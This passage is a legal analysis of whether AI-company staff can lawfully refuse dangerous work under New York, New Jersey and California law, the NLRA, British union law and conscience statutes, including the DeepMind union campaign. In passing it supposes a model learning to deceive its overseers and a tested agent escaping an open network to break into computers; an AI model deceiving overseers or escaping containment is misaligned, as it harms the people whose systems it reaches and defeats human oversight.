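Even so, *Lawlor* is limited support for an AI employee. The court was deciding only whether to dismiss the complaint, before anything had been proved. Lawlor had complained rather than refused to work, and he had also alleged violations of the state's COVID-19 orders. The opinion doesn't discuss the 2022 amendment. And by June 2020 the virus was known to be deadly, while an AI employee might have to convince a court that the danger exists.

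Employers can fairly object that New York's section 740 could require a jury to assess a disagreement between experts about an AI model, when the *Pierce* majority didn't want courts to settle debatable scientific questions. But the jury would only have to decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable and the danger she feared was substantial and specific, not which expert was right. British tribunals decide a similar question under *Oudahar*.

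### California Labor Code 1102.5(c)

California's main protection for refusals is much narrower. Section 1102.5(c) of its Labor Code protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local regulation. It applies to violations of any kind, while section 6311 covers only workplace safety. Section 1102.5(c) doesn't protect an employee who refuses to take part in a lawful practice, however dangerous.

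Section 1102.5 protects an employee who discloses information with reasonable cause to believe that it shows a violation. Its provision on refusals doesn't mention belief and covers activities that "would result in" a violation. An employee who refuses because of an honest mistake about the law may therefore not be protected, although a report based on the same mistake could be.

California's public-policy exception doesn't create a general right to refuse dangerous but lawful work. The man who refused to help fix prices was refusing to break the law, and California courts have since required the policy behind such a claim to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, doesn't create a general right to refuse either.

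### The three cases under state law

The outcome depends heavily on where the employee works. If a San Francisco company has staff in New York, section 740 could protect an employee there, while a colleague doing the same work in California has no equivalent right. The table lists the fact that would most help each employee in each state.

| Employee | New Jersey | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
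| Trainer | An accepted industry standard for protecting weights that the company doesn't meet | Evidence of a particular weakness that a thief could exploit | A law or regulation that the training run would violate |
| Evaluator | An accepted rule for isolating tests, or a clear policy against the likely intrusion | A route from the test to systems on which people's safety depends | Proof that running the test would break computer-crime law |
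| Deployer | A shared release threshold that the model exceeds | Test results that support her view of the danger | A legal duty that the release would breach |

The trainer's position is closest to Pierce's, because both object at an early stage, when the work itself hurts nobody, and both have colleagues who disagree. In New Jersey, her company would cite the court's point that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work. The trainer could reply, as Pierce could not, that no American agency has to approve a model before release, and that a thief could use a stolen model without approval anyway. She would still need to identify a clear mandate of public policy. General statements that AI companies should guard their models would not be enough under *Hitesman*, but a detailed security standard that the leading companies had all agreed to follow might be enough under *Mehlman*.

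New York would not require a standard, but the trainer would have to describe a "specific" danger. Her worry that the model might learn to deceive its overseers is probably too general. The risk of theft is easier to specify, especially if an internal security test has shown that someone could copy the weights. She would do better to give that weakness as her reason for refusing. Otherwise the company will describe her refusal as opposition to large models, and a court may see it as speculation.

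The evaluator has the most specific claim of the three in New York, since he can identify the test, the network and the likely failure. Anthropic's and AISI's incidents in 2026 also make it hard to call his fear speculative. His claim is still weak on the kind of harm, because breaking into a company's servers may not endanger "the public health or safety." His claim is much stronger if the agent could reach a hospital or a water system.

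New Jersey's wording helps the evaluator more on this point, because CEPA also covers the public "welfare." Laws against breaking into computers express a clear public policy, and a refusal can qualify for protection even if the company would not be guilty of a crime. The company would cite *Hitesman* and reply that those laws set no standard for isolating a test network. The judge would have to decide how closely the policy must relate to the test. *Mehlman* helps the evaluator, because the drinking-water limit in that case did not directly apply to gasoline, but the limit was only part of the evidence.

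In California he would have to show that the test would break the law. An accidental escape probably wouldn't break it, because computer-crime laws generally require intent. But if he tells his manager in writing that the network is open to the internet, and she orders him to start the test anyway, the company will find it harder to call a later intrusion accidental. In all three states, that message is probably the most useful evidence he could create.

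The deployer's job resembles Lippman's, but her dispute resembles Pierce's. Her colleagues' disagreement would be a serious problem in New Jersey, where a clear mandate of public policy can't be controversial or unsettled. The laws against biological weapons show that the public opposes the harm, but they don't specify how much help a chatbot may give before its release becomes unacceptable. Pierce's mistake was to describe the risk only as debatable. If the deployer believes the model is dangerous, she should say so and be ready to bring an expert who agrees. It would also help if a government testing body had warned against the release, since the *Pierce* majority said that it would have seen the case differently if Ortho had ignored the FDA.

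She has a reasonable chance under New York law. The danger is plainly substantial, and test results showing that the model helps with a particular step in making a pathogen would make it specific. Her company would argue that nobody gets hurt unless a stranger commits a crime. The harm in *Lawlor* also depended on what other people did, but they didn't have to intend it, and a court might consider that difference important. The company's best evidence would be a competent review in which the reviewers considered her concerns and explained why they disagreed. That wouldn't automatically defeat her claim, but it would make her belief look less reasonable.

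The trainer and the deployer would almost certainly lose in California, unless the company was breaking a law such as SB 53. That law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the deployer's refusal could count as a refusal to break the law if the release breached the framework.

All three should be careful about resigning. Ortho didn't cut Pierce's pay when it took her off the project, and the court never decided whether resigning barred her claim. New York counts demotion as retaliation, and a safety lead who loses her authority over releases could plausibly claim that she was demoted, even if her salary stays the same. But an evaluator whose manager moves him to an equivalent project may not have suffered any punishment.

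## Refusing together: strikes and union agreements

Under the state laws on dangerous practices, an employee who refuses work usually has to justify her fear in court, but employees who refuse together may not have to. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions and strikes, protects most private-sector employees who act jointly over their working conditions, even if they have no union. Unionized employees can also bargain for a contract that lets each of them refuse certain tasks. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to win a contract like that under British law.

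### Walking out without a union

The leading case on joint refusals by non-union workers is the US Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). On a January day in 1959 when the temperature outside never rose above 22 degrees Fahrenheit, the furnace that heated a machine shop in Baltimore broke down. Seven workers decided that the shop was too cold to work in and went home together, and the company fired them for leaving without permission.

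A federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had not first made a specific demand that it could accept or reject. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a walkout can be protected even if the workers haven't presented a demand. Section 7 of the NLRA protects "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection." The seven had no union to speak for them, and they had complained about the cold before.

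The Court also held that it doesn't matter whether walking out was reasonable. A worker who relies on OSHA's refusal rule has to show a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, while the machinists only had to show they had acted together over their working conditions.

Section 7 usually protects employees only if at least two of them act together. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the Act, makes an exception for an employee who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to join in. If the trainer wants to rely on section 7, she should therefore talk to her colleagues before she declines to launch the run.

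The protection has gaps even for a group. An employer can't fire workers for striking, but if the strike is over an ordinary workplace demand, it can hire permanent replacements and take the strikers back only when jobs open up. Employees also can't take a section 7 case to court themselves. They must file a charge with the Board within six months, and its general counsel decides whether to prosecute. According to a Fortune (2021) report on a trial over earlier firings of activists at Google, the Board can order reinstatement with back pay but can't impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years.

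### Abnormally dangerous conditions

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 gives stronger protection in far fewer cases. Employees who stop work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not legally on strike, so they don't break the no-strike promise that many union contracts contain. Their employer also can't permanently replace them.

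In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court decided how much proof of danger a union needs to justify a walkout despite a no-strike promise. In 1971, the flow of fresh air had dropped sharply at a Pennsylvania coal mine, and some assistant foremen faced criminal charges over false airflow records. The company let two of them return, and the miners walked out rather than work under them. The union's contract sent disputes to arbitration, which the Court interpreted as a promise not to strike over them. The appeals court had excused the walkout because the miners honestly believed they were in danger, but the Supreme Court required the union to present "ascertainable, objective evidence" that an abnormally dangerous condition existed. A federal district court quoted this test when it applied the decision soon afterward in *United States Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers*.

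This is much stricter than *Washington Aluminum*, but the miners, unlike the machinists, had a contract. An AI employee without a union has made no promise not to strike, so section 502 would help her mainly by preventing the company from permanently replacing her.

It was unclear how section 502 applied to harm that builds up slowly. In 1981, union members at TNS, a Tennessee company that made ammunition parts from depleted uranium, walked out over their exposure to the metal, and the company hired permanent replacements. The Board first ruled against the workers, and a court sent the case back. In 1999 the Board decided that slow harm could qualify if workers' exposure had reached the point where any more would create an unacceptable risk of future injury. It ruled for the workers on that basis, but the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the order in 2002, twenty-one years after the walkout.

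Reviewers of violent and abusive material have more to gain from the Board's reasoning in *TNS* than anyone else discussed so far. Their injuries also build up over many shifts, and a group of reviewers with medical diagnoses could argue that they could not safely review another batch. They would still have to persuade a court that disturbing images can make a workplace abnormally dangerous. Section 502 requires the danger to be at the place of employment, so the trainer, the evaluator and the deployer would probably fail under it whatever evidence they had.

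### One worker and a union contract

A union contract can also protect a worker who refuses alone. James Brown drove a garbage truck for City Disposal Systems in Michigan. In May 1979 his truck was out of order, and the company told him to take another. Two days earlier, a colleague struggling with that truck's brakes had nearly hit him. Brown refused to drive it, went home and lost his job.

Under Brown's union contract, the company could not require employees to take unsafe vehicles onto the road, and employees could refuse to drive one unless the refusal was "unjustified." Brown didn't mention the contract when he refused. The company argued that he had acted only for himself, so his refusal was not concerted.

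In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an employee who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a union contract is engaged in concerted activity. The majority reasoned that workers act together to win such a right, and that each employee who invokes it continues that joint action. The employee can turn out to be wrong, and doesn't have to cite the clause as long as the employer can reasonably tell what the complaint is about. The dissenters thought a complaint about a contract was no more a joint act than any other personal complaint. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the employee's refusal was protected as well as concerted. A concerted refusal may be unprotected if the contract limits the right, for example by requiring employees to keep working while an arbitrator decides.

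The evaluator could use a clause much like Brown's. Suppose his union contract said that nobody has to start a test of a dangerous model until a second person has confirmed that the network is sealed. If he refused because he reasonably thought nobody had checked, he could file a grievance under the contract and a charge with the Board. He would not have to prove that the agent would have escaped or that anybody would have been hurt, because the clause would require the check before every such test. But almost no AI staff in the United States have a union contract, and any who want one first have to organize.

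### Which AI staff and which refusals fall outside the NLRA

The NLRA doesn't protect supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, or to effectively recommend such decisions. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning employees who help set the employer's policies and have discretion in carrying them out. A research engineer like the trainer is probably protected, unless she directs the work of a team.

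The deployer is in a weaker position because she approves releases. If she checks a model against criteria that executives wrote, she could argue that she is a professional applying her expertise, whom the NLRA covers. If she helps write the criteria or can waive them, the company will say she is a manager and therefore not covered. So the more influence an employee has over whether a dangerous model is released, the less likely she is to have a legal right to strike over it.

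Some AI staff may lose the Board's protection because of who employs them. In February 2026 the Board dropped its case over eight engineers whom SpaceX fired after they joined an open letter criticizing its chief executive, Elon Musk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026), a separate agency that oversees airlines and railroads had claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX, partly on the grounds that "space transport includes air travel." The law that covers airline and railroad workers has no equivalent protection for joint action, so people who work on AI for SpaceX would presumably lack that protection too. The engineers have also sued under California law, in a case that doesn't depend on the Board.

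Employees covered by the Act can still lose its protection by refusing only some of their work. The Board and the courts have long treated such refusals as unprotected partial strikes, reasoning that employees can't stay on the job, collect their pay and choose their own duties. The Board has presumed that a single joint refusal to work overtime is protected, but it has not extended that presumption to a pattern of refusals.

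This is a serious problem for AI staff, because a right to refuse is a right to decline a particular task while staying in the job. It also conflicts with OSHA's advice to decline the task and stay at the worksite. The machinists in *Washington Aluminum* were legally protected because they stopped work and left. If the trainer and three colleagues decline to launch the run but keep doing their other work, the company can argue that it is allowed to fire them all. If all four walk out, they have a better claim, but they must still show that the dispute concerns their own interests as employees.

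That requirement is usually the hardest to meet for people who fear for the public. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that section 7 can protect political advocacy outside the workplace, but recognized that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be protected. In 2004, the Board applied the same idea to two employees of a nursing home in New York State who had called a government hotline about excessive heat in the building. The machinists in Baltimore had won because they were cold themselves, but the Board found the nursing home employees' calls unprotected because they had acted out of concern for the residents.

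An AI group would therefore do better to demand something for its own members, such as a promise that the company won't punish anyone who declines to work on a training run. That demand concerns discipline, which is clearly a working condition, while a demand to cancel the run concerns the company's product. The evaluator and his colleagues could add that they don't want to be blamed, sued or prosecuted if an agent they were told to launch breaks into somebody's computers. Employers would call this a pretext, and how much a mixed motive matters is in dispute at the Board.

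### The Project Nimbus dismissals

The clearest test so far of how the NLRA treats AI workers who protest over an outside cause came from Google. On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week and more over the following days. The protesters' group, No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50, which Google had not confirmed.

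At the end of April the workers filed charges with the Board, alleging that Google had fired or suspended them for protected activity. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, written about two and a half years later, reports that no outcome has become public.

Google said it fired people for disrupting and occupying its offices and making colleagues feel unsafe. That would be a strong defense against those who sat in, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that the NLRA doesn't protect employees who seize their employer's property. It would be much weaker against the others, and some of the fired workers said that many of those fired had never entered the offices during the protest.

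The Board's lawyers have since considered a similar case at Microsoft. *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026), by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, describes their memo. An employee had been posting about the war in Gaza on the company's internal platform since 2023, and in May 2024 two employees began pressing the company to stop selling cloud services to Israel's government. Later that year, two workers asked colleagues to join a protest at headquarters. Security told them to move it off company property, they refused, and the company fired them. Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* identifies the employer as Microsoft.

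An attorney in the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded that the protest was too loosely connected to working conditions and told the regional office not to prosecute. The invitation had not indicated that the event was about workplace concerns. The attorney's memo isn't a Board ruling, and it concerns a protest rather than a refusal to work. But because employees can't bring these cases themselves, a decision not to prosecute generally ends the matter.

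The general counsel, Crystal Carey, signaled in a footnote that she will ask the Board to overturn a 2024 decision. That decision protects an activity if the NLRA covers one of its objectives, "even when other objectives may predominate." The decision is the best precedent for AI staff who want a right to decline work mainly because they fear for the public. If Carey succeeds, a company could defeat their claim by showing that public safety was their main concern, which they would probably have said openly.

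The Board's enlarged Republican majority has also dropped a set of tests that gave workers leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A group that refuses work therefore has more reason to stay polite.

### The DeepMind campaign in London

The Google DeepMind staff who want a union share the Nimbus protesters' concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as developing weapons. More than 600 employees opposed Google's agreement in the spring of 2026 to let the US Defense Department use its models for classified work.

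In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to ask Google to recognize the union, and 98 percent were in favor. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says that "unprecedented numbers" of employees had joined in the preceding months, but doesn't give a figure. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize." Only union members voted, so the result is good evidence that they were united but doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

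The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Google and gave it ten working days to respond. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the workers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its abandoned promise on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

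Google rejected the request for union recognition on May 19 but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the offer opened a 20-working-day negotiation period, which the two sides could extend, and delayed any attempt to force recognition.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset. On November 12 the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order an employer to recognize a union, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The organizers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff that day, urging them to take part.

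Steinhorn wrote on December 1 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the vote was coming soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people if more employees voted yes than no. WIRED had put the number at roughly 1,000. The organizers hope that more than half of the office will vote. Until this year, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 percent of everyone it would represent. The government lowered these thresholds in April, according to *Trade Union Access Is Coming. Is Your Workplace Ready?* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

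The same reforms gave unions a right to ask for access to workplaces from October 30. Google quickly made an access agreement with another union, Prospect, which can now hold sessions in Google's offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The deal covers about 7,000 employees but leaves out DeepMind, where Google expects to make a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which cites the Guardian.

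### Whether a union can bargain for a right to refuse

Google maintains that even if a union wins the ballot, it can't make the company negotiate over which projects people work on. Google described the unions' request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday." LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* adds that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside the scope of bargaining. Steinhorn reports the same argument from the employees' side.

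Google is largely right about what the law can force it to do. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add others. A right to refuse projects is not one of those subjects. According to LBC, even the unions' letter in May asked for recognition on those three subjects.

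Google could still agree to negotiate over a refusal clause. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists "allocation of work or duties" and disciplinary matters among the subjects that collective bargaining can cover in Britain. A clause that lets an engineer decline a military project and protects her from discipline would fit under both. Ending the military contracts themselves would not fit easily under any subject on the list.

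If the union won such a clause, it would also need to make the clause enforceable. Lewis Silkin's guide explains that most collective agreements in Britain are "binding in honour only," so neither side can take the other to court for breaking one. The union could get around this by wording the clause so that it becomes part of each employee's contract. An engineer whom DeepMind punished for using it could then sue for breach of contract herself, whereas Brown needed the Board to take up his case.

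### Whether British staff could strike over it

The union could also strike for the clause, even without recognition. British law protects a strike only if the union holds a proper ballot, gives the employer notice, and is striking over a "trade dispute." Since 1982 this has meant a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects much like those on Lewis Silkin's list. A strike to make Google leave a military contract might fail that test as a political strike, and Google could ask a court to stop it.

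A strike for a contractual right to refuse certain work has a better chance of being lawful than a strike against the work itself. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action in *BBC v Hearn* because the dispute wasn't about the staff's terms of employment. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the union could have made it one by asking the BBC for a contract clause saying that members need not take part in broadcasts to South Africa, and then going into dispute if the BBC refused.

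That is almost exactly what the DeepMind staff are demanding. But Lord Cross later warned, in a 1982 House of Lords case about a shipping boycott, that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by insisting that the employer put suitable terms into its contracts. Google would argue that the refusal clause is a device for attacking its military work, and could cite the campaign's other demands as evidence.

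The staff can reasonably answer that they build the models, and that an engineer who objects to working on a weapons project has a personal stake in whether her employer can assign her to it. Steinhorn reports that the organizers want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that may help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. A court would probably be more receptive if the union balloted only on the refusal clause, not on the military contracts.

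A clause based on moral grounds would also help people with other fears. In London, the deployer could use it to refuse to approve a model without showing that a reasonable person would share her view of the test results. The trainer, who loses under most of the laws discussed so far because the danger she fears is remote, would not have to say when the harm might occur. The organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example in Britain. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there.

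### Research strikes and conditional pledges

Some DeepMind staff are considering a "research strike," a tactic that falls between refusing a task and walking out. Computer Weekly describes it as abstaining from work expected to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Employees would keep doing the rest of their jobs. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, a DeepMind software developer said staff would discuss a research strike, or stopping work on any improvements to Gemini, if management ignored the concerns they raised through the union.

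In the United States, a research strike looks like a clear case of a partial strike, so Google could probably fire the people who took part. In Britain, a union can ballot its members on industrial action short of a full strike, and employees who join after a proper ballot are protected from dismissal for taking part. Their employer can still refuse to accept partial work and withhold pay. DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and Computer Weekly reports that staff globally are considering the tactic. Engineers in London could therefore be protected from dismissal while colleagues in California who take the same action are not.

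A research strike is also hard to define. Nobody can say in advance which experiments will significantly improve a model, and an employee could do less ambitious work without telling anyone. That might slow the company down, but managers can't respond to a demand they don't know about. An open research strike would need a list of projects that members had agreed to stop. The list would also help a court decide whether employees had gone beyond what they voted for.

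Another proposal, a conditional pledge among AI researchers, addresses the fear of going first. Each signer promises to stop a certain kind of work, such as training models above a certain size, but only once enough others have made the same promise. If a trusted outsider keeps the names secret until then, an employer can't single out the first signers. A pledge across several companies would also address the objection that refusing at one company only helps its rivals.

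Unlike a union contract, a pledge like this is only a promise, and signers might back out when the time came to stop work, particularly if they doubted that colleagues elsewhere would keep their word. Signers would also have little legal protection. American signers could say they were acting together, but a pledge made to protect the public has the same legal problem as the Microsoft protest, and stopping only one kind of work would again be a partial strike. British signers who stopped work without a ballot would lose the main protection against dismissal. They also couldn't lawfully strike to support employees in a dispute with a different company, so London staff would need a trade dispute with their own employer.

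Antitrust law could complicate a pledge among researchers at several companies. American law largely exempts employees who act together over their wages and working conditions, but the exemption may not cover an agreement among researchers to hold back a product. Researchers would be safer planning the pledge without their employers, since a manager's help could make it look like an agreement between the companies.

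## Refusing on grounds of conscience

The moral-refusal clause that DeepMind's organizers want would let an engineer decline a project without proving it was dangerous. A few laws already protect refusals on moral grounds, mostly for medical staff and people with religious objections.

### Conviction instead of proof

When a worker relies on a right to refuse dangerous work, a court asks what she knew and what a reasonable person would have concluded from it, but for a right of conscience it asks whether she really believes that taking part would be wrong. A nurse who objects to abortion doesn't have to show that the operation is unsafe, and her manager may have to excuse her even while thinking she is completely mistaken.

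Employers can contest a worker's sincerity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, looks at whether the employee has acted inconsistently with the belief, whether she wants the exemption for other reasons, and whether the timing is suspicious. An engineer who objects to a training run after launching four others without complaint is likely to face questions about her sincerity, although people's beliefs can change.

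A right to refuse work on grounds of conscience is easier to claim than a right to refuse dangerous work, but it achieves less. If an evaluator refuses a test because the network is open, the colleague who takes over can refuse for the same reason, so the manager has some incentive to close it. If the evaluator refuses because he thinks it wrong to build hacking agents, the manager has no hazard to fix, and a colleague who doesn't share that view has no grounds to refuse. Military drafts have similarly excused pacifists and called up other people.

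### Researchers on health department money

The American law that comes closest to a conscience right for researchers is part of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. Congress passed the first of them in 1973, after *Roe v. Wade*, to protect people who did not want to take part in abortions or sterilizations. In July 1974 it added two provisions that go well beyond those procedures.

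Paragraph (d) of *Sterilization or abortion*, a section of the U.S. Code, provides that "No individual shall be required to perform or assist" in any part of a "health service program or research activity" funded even partly by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if taking part would be contrary to the person's "religious beliefs or moral convictions." The paragraph doesn't restrict "individual" to medical staff, so a programmer on such a project can use it. She doesn't need to show danger, illegality or urgency, or that her view is reasonable.

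Paragraph (c)(2) applies to organizations with an HHS grant or contract for biomedical or behavioral research. They may not punish staff for refusing, on the same grounds, to assist in any lawful research, even research HHS didn't fund. But it protects only physicians and "other health care personnel," which would leave out most AI staff.

Congress added these provisions the year before Grace Pierce objected to the saccharin formula, but paragraph (d) would have helped her only if HHS's predecessor was paying for Ortho's research. In practice, paragraph (d) does not cover AI companies' training runs either, because the companies pay for them mainly with money from investors and customers. But if the National Institutes of Health, which is part of HHS, paid a university laboratory to train a model on virus genomes, a programmer there who thought it wrong to build such a model could refuse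 to work on it under paragraph (d).

### Why objectors can't sue

In 2004 Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, an operating-room nurse, took a job at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and, she says, signed a form stating that she would not take part in abortions. She alleges that her supervisors forced her to assist in one in May 2009. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her in 2010 (*Cenzon-DeCarlo v. Mount Sinai Hospital*, reproduced on FindLaw).

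The nurse had sued under paragraph (c). The judges explained that only Congress can create a right to sue under a federal law, and they found no evidence that it had done so here. Paragraph (c) restricts what funded organizations may do, and the Supreme Court had warned against reading that kind of wording as permission for private lawsuits. The judges accepted that Congress might have given the nurse a right without giving her a way to enforce it.

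She then lost in state court too. New York's conscience statute makes a violation a misdemeanor, but the judge held that it doesn't let the objector sue, according to Betz's *Private Right of Inaction* (2024).

Two federal trial courts have since ruled on paragraph (d) itself. In 2015 a Florida judge considered the case of a nurse-midwife who had been turned down for a job at a clinic because she belonged to an association of anti-abortion obstetricians. The judge thought the paragraph's wording and its heading, "Individual Rights," strongly suggested an individual right, but saw no sign that Congress meant to let people sue to enforce it. In 2017 a Vermont judge reached the same result in two sentences, citing the Second Circuit.

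Betz argues that both rulings are wrong. Paragraph (c) begins "No entity," while paragraph (d) begins with the individual and what nobody may require of him. The Second Circuit never considered paragraph (d), although it loosely called the disputed provision "Section 300." The Florida judge also treated HHS's complaint process as the enforcement method Congress had chosen, but HHS created that process only in 2008, about 35 years after the first of the amendments.

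The argument about dates is good, but the Supreme Court now requires evidence that Congress intended a remedy as well as a right. Paragraph (d) doesn't mention remedies, so a researcher who sued under it would probably lose.

Her other option is to complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate and, where the law allows, withhold or end the employer's funding. How actively the office enforces the law has depended on who is president. In December 2020 the Justice Department sued a Vermont hospital, alleging that it had scheduled nurses to assist in abortions despite their objections, even though other staff were available. The government dropped the case in 2021, after three courts had struck down the Trump administration's broad version of the enforcement rule. Betz writes that the staff were left without a remedy.

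The second Trump administration has taken up conscience protections again. In a letter of January 21, *Safeguarding Federal Conscience and Related Protections in Health Care* (2026), HHS promised "vigorous enforcement." In May the department said it would revive a conscience division that the Biden administration had dissolved, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. reopens religious liberty division at HHS for anti-abortion conscience protections* (2026). The letter describes the research provisions as still in force, but the recent Church Amendments investigations it cites all concern hospitals and health systems. A programmer on an HHS-funded AI project would be an unusual complainant, and she couldn't make the office take her case.

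### Religious accommodation under Title VII

Employees outside health care must rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to employers with at least 15 employees. An employer must accommodate a worker's religious observance or practice unless this would cause "undue hardship on the conduct of the employer's business." The worker must take her complaint to the EEOC first, but can then sue on her own.

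The EEOC's guideline, 29 CFR 1605.1, defines religious practices to include "moral or ethical beliefs as to what is right and wrong" that a person sincerely holds "with the strength of traditional religious views." A belief can qualify even if no church teaches it. The agency took this standard from two Supreme Court cases about the military draft. In one of them, *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Court sided with a man who had refused to fight in a war and had denied that his reasons were religious.

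For decades employers could defend themselves so easily that the definition hardly mattered. After the airline TWA hired Larry Hardison, he had a religious conversion and stopped working on his Sabbath. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1977, writing that TWA didn't have to bear more than a "de minimis," or trifling, cost. Many lower courts treated that phrase as the whole test.

The Supreme Court unanimously corrected this in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian mail carrier, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels on that day. He transferred to a rural post office with seven employees, but Sunday deliveries started there too. His colleagues covered for him, the Postal Service disciplined him repeatedly, and he resigned.

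An employer must now show that the accommodation would cause "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business." Courts have to consider the employer's size, operating costs and type of work. Extra work for colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and resentment of religion or of the idea of accommodating it doesn't count. An employer that rejects one solution must consider others, such as voluntary shift swaps. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Groff should win under this test.

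Betz expects hospitals to keep refusing nurses' requests for conscience exemptions fairly easily, because they are short of staff. A large AI company would find it harder to refuse an engineer's request. It may have dozens of engineers who can launch a training run, and asking a different one to do it costs very little. If most of the team objected, the company would have a good defense for refusing, since leaving a cluster of thousands of chips idle is expensive.

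The accommodation may not be one the employee wants. An engineer who asks not to launch one run could be transferred to a job working on billing software. Title VII also doesn't cover independent contractors, so a freelance tester has no claim under it.

### When a forecast counts as a belief

An AI employee may have more trouble showing that her objection is a moral belief. Most refusals on safety grounds combine a moral belief, such as "It is wrong to help build something that could kill millions," with a prediction, such as "Somebody will probably steal these weights." A person with no moral objection to the work could make the same prediction.

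The main opinion in *Welsh* distinguished moral objectors from people whose objection to war rests "solely upon considerations of policy, pragmatism, or expediency." Much of the writing on AI risk sounds like policy because it compares probabilities, timelines and what competitors would do. If an employee's memos make the same comparisons, a company's lawyer could cite them to argue that her objection is not a moral one.

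In a similar case, Paul Fallon, a Pennsylvania hospital worker, refused a flu vaccine because he believed that people should not harm their own bodies and that the vaccine might do more harm than good. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against him in 2017. It regarded his objection as medical and thought that a single moral principle about avoiding harm didn't amount to anything like a religion.

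Other judges have been more lenient. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit allowed two Wisconsin hospital workers to continue their case over a COVID-19 vaccine requirement, although their religious objections depended partly on worries about safety. Those workers were Christians who had prayed about their decision. An AI researcher with no religious background would have to show that her moral view alone was as important in her life as religion was in theirs.

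One way to tell a researcher's moral objection from a prediction is to ask whether a lower risk would change her mind. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and then learns that it is 1 percent. If she would now launch the run because the benefits outweigh the risk, her objection was a cost-benefit calculation. If she would still refuse because she thinks nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, she has a moral principle that the EEOC's definition could cover. The principle must be one she really holds, not one her lawyers supply after she has lost her job.

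### Quitting over tank turrets

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked at a foundry in Indiana that made sheet steel. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for military tanks. He looked for another job in the company, found that every remaining department was making weapons, and asked for a layoff. The company refused, so he quit, and the state denied him unemployment benefits.

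The US Supreme Court ruled for Thomas in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), with one justice dissenting. The state court had described his decision as a personal philosophical choice, partly because he was willing to produce steel that might end up in a tank, and because another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that Thomas had drawn a line and that it was not for the Court to call that line unreasonable. He added that people of the same faith could disagree about what it required.

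The trainer may be willing to clean data for a large model but not to launch its training run. Her company could call that distinction arbitrary, but under *Thomas* she only has to be sincere in drawing it.

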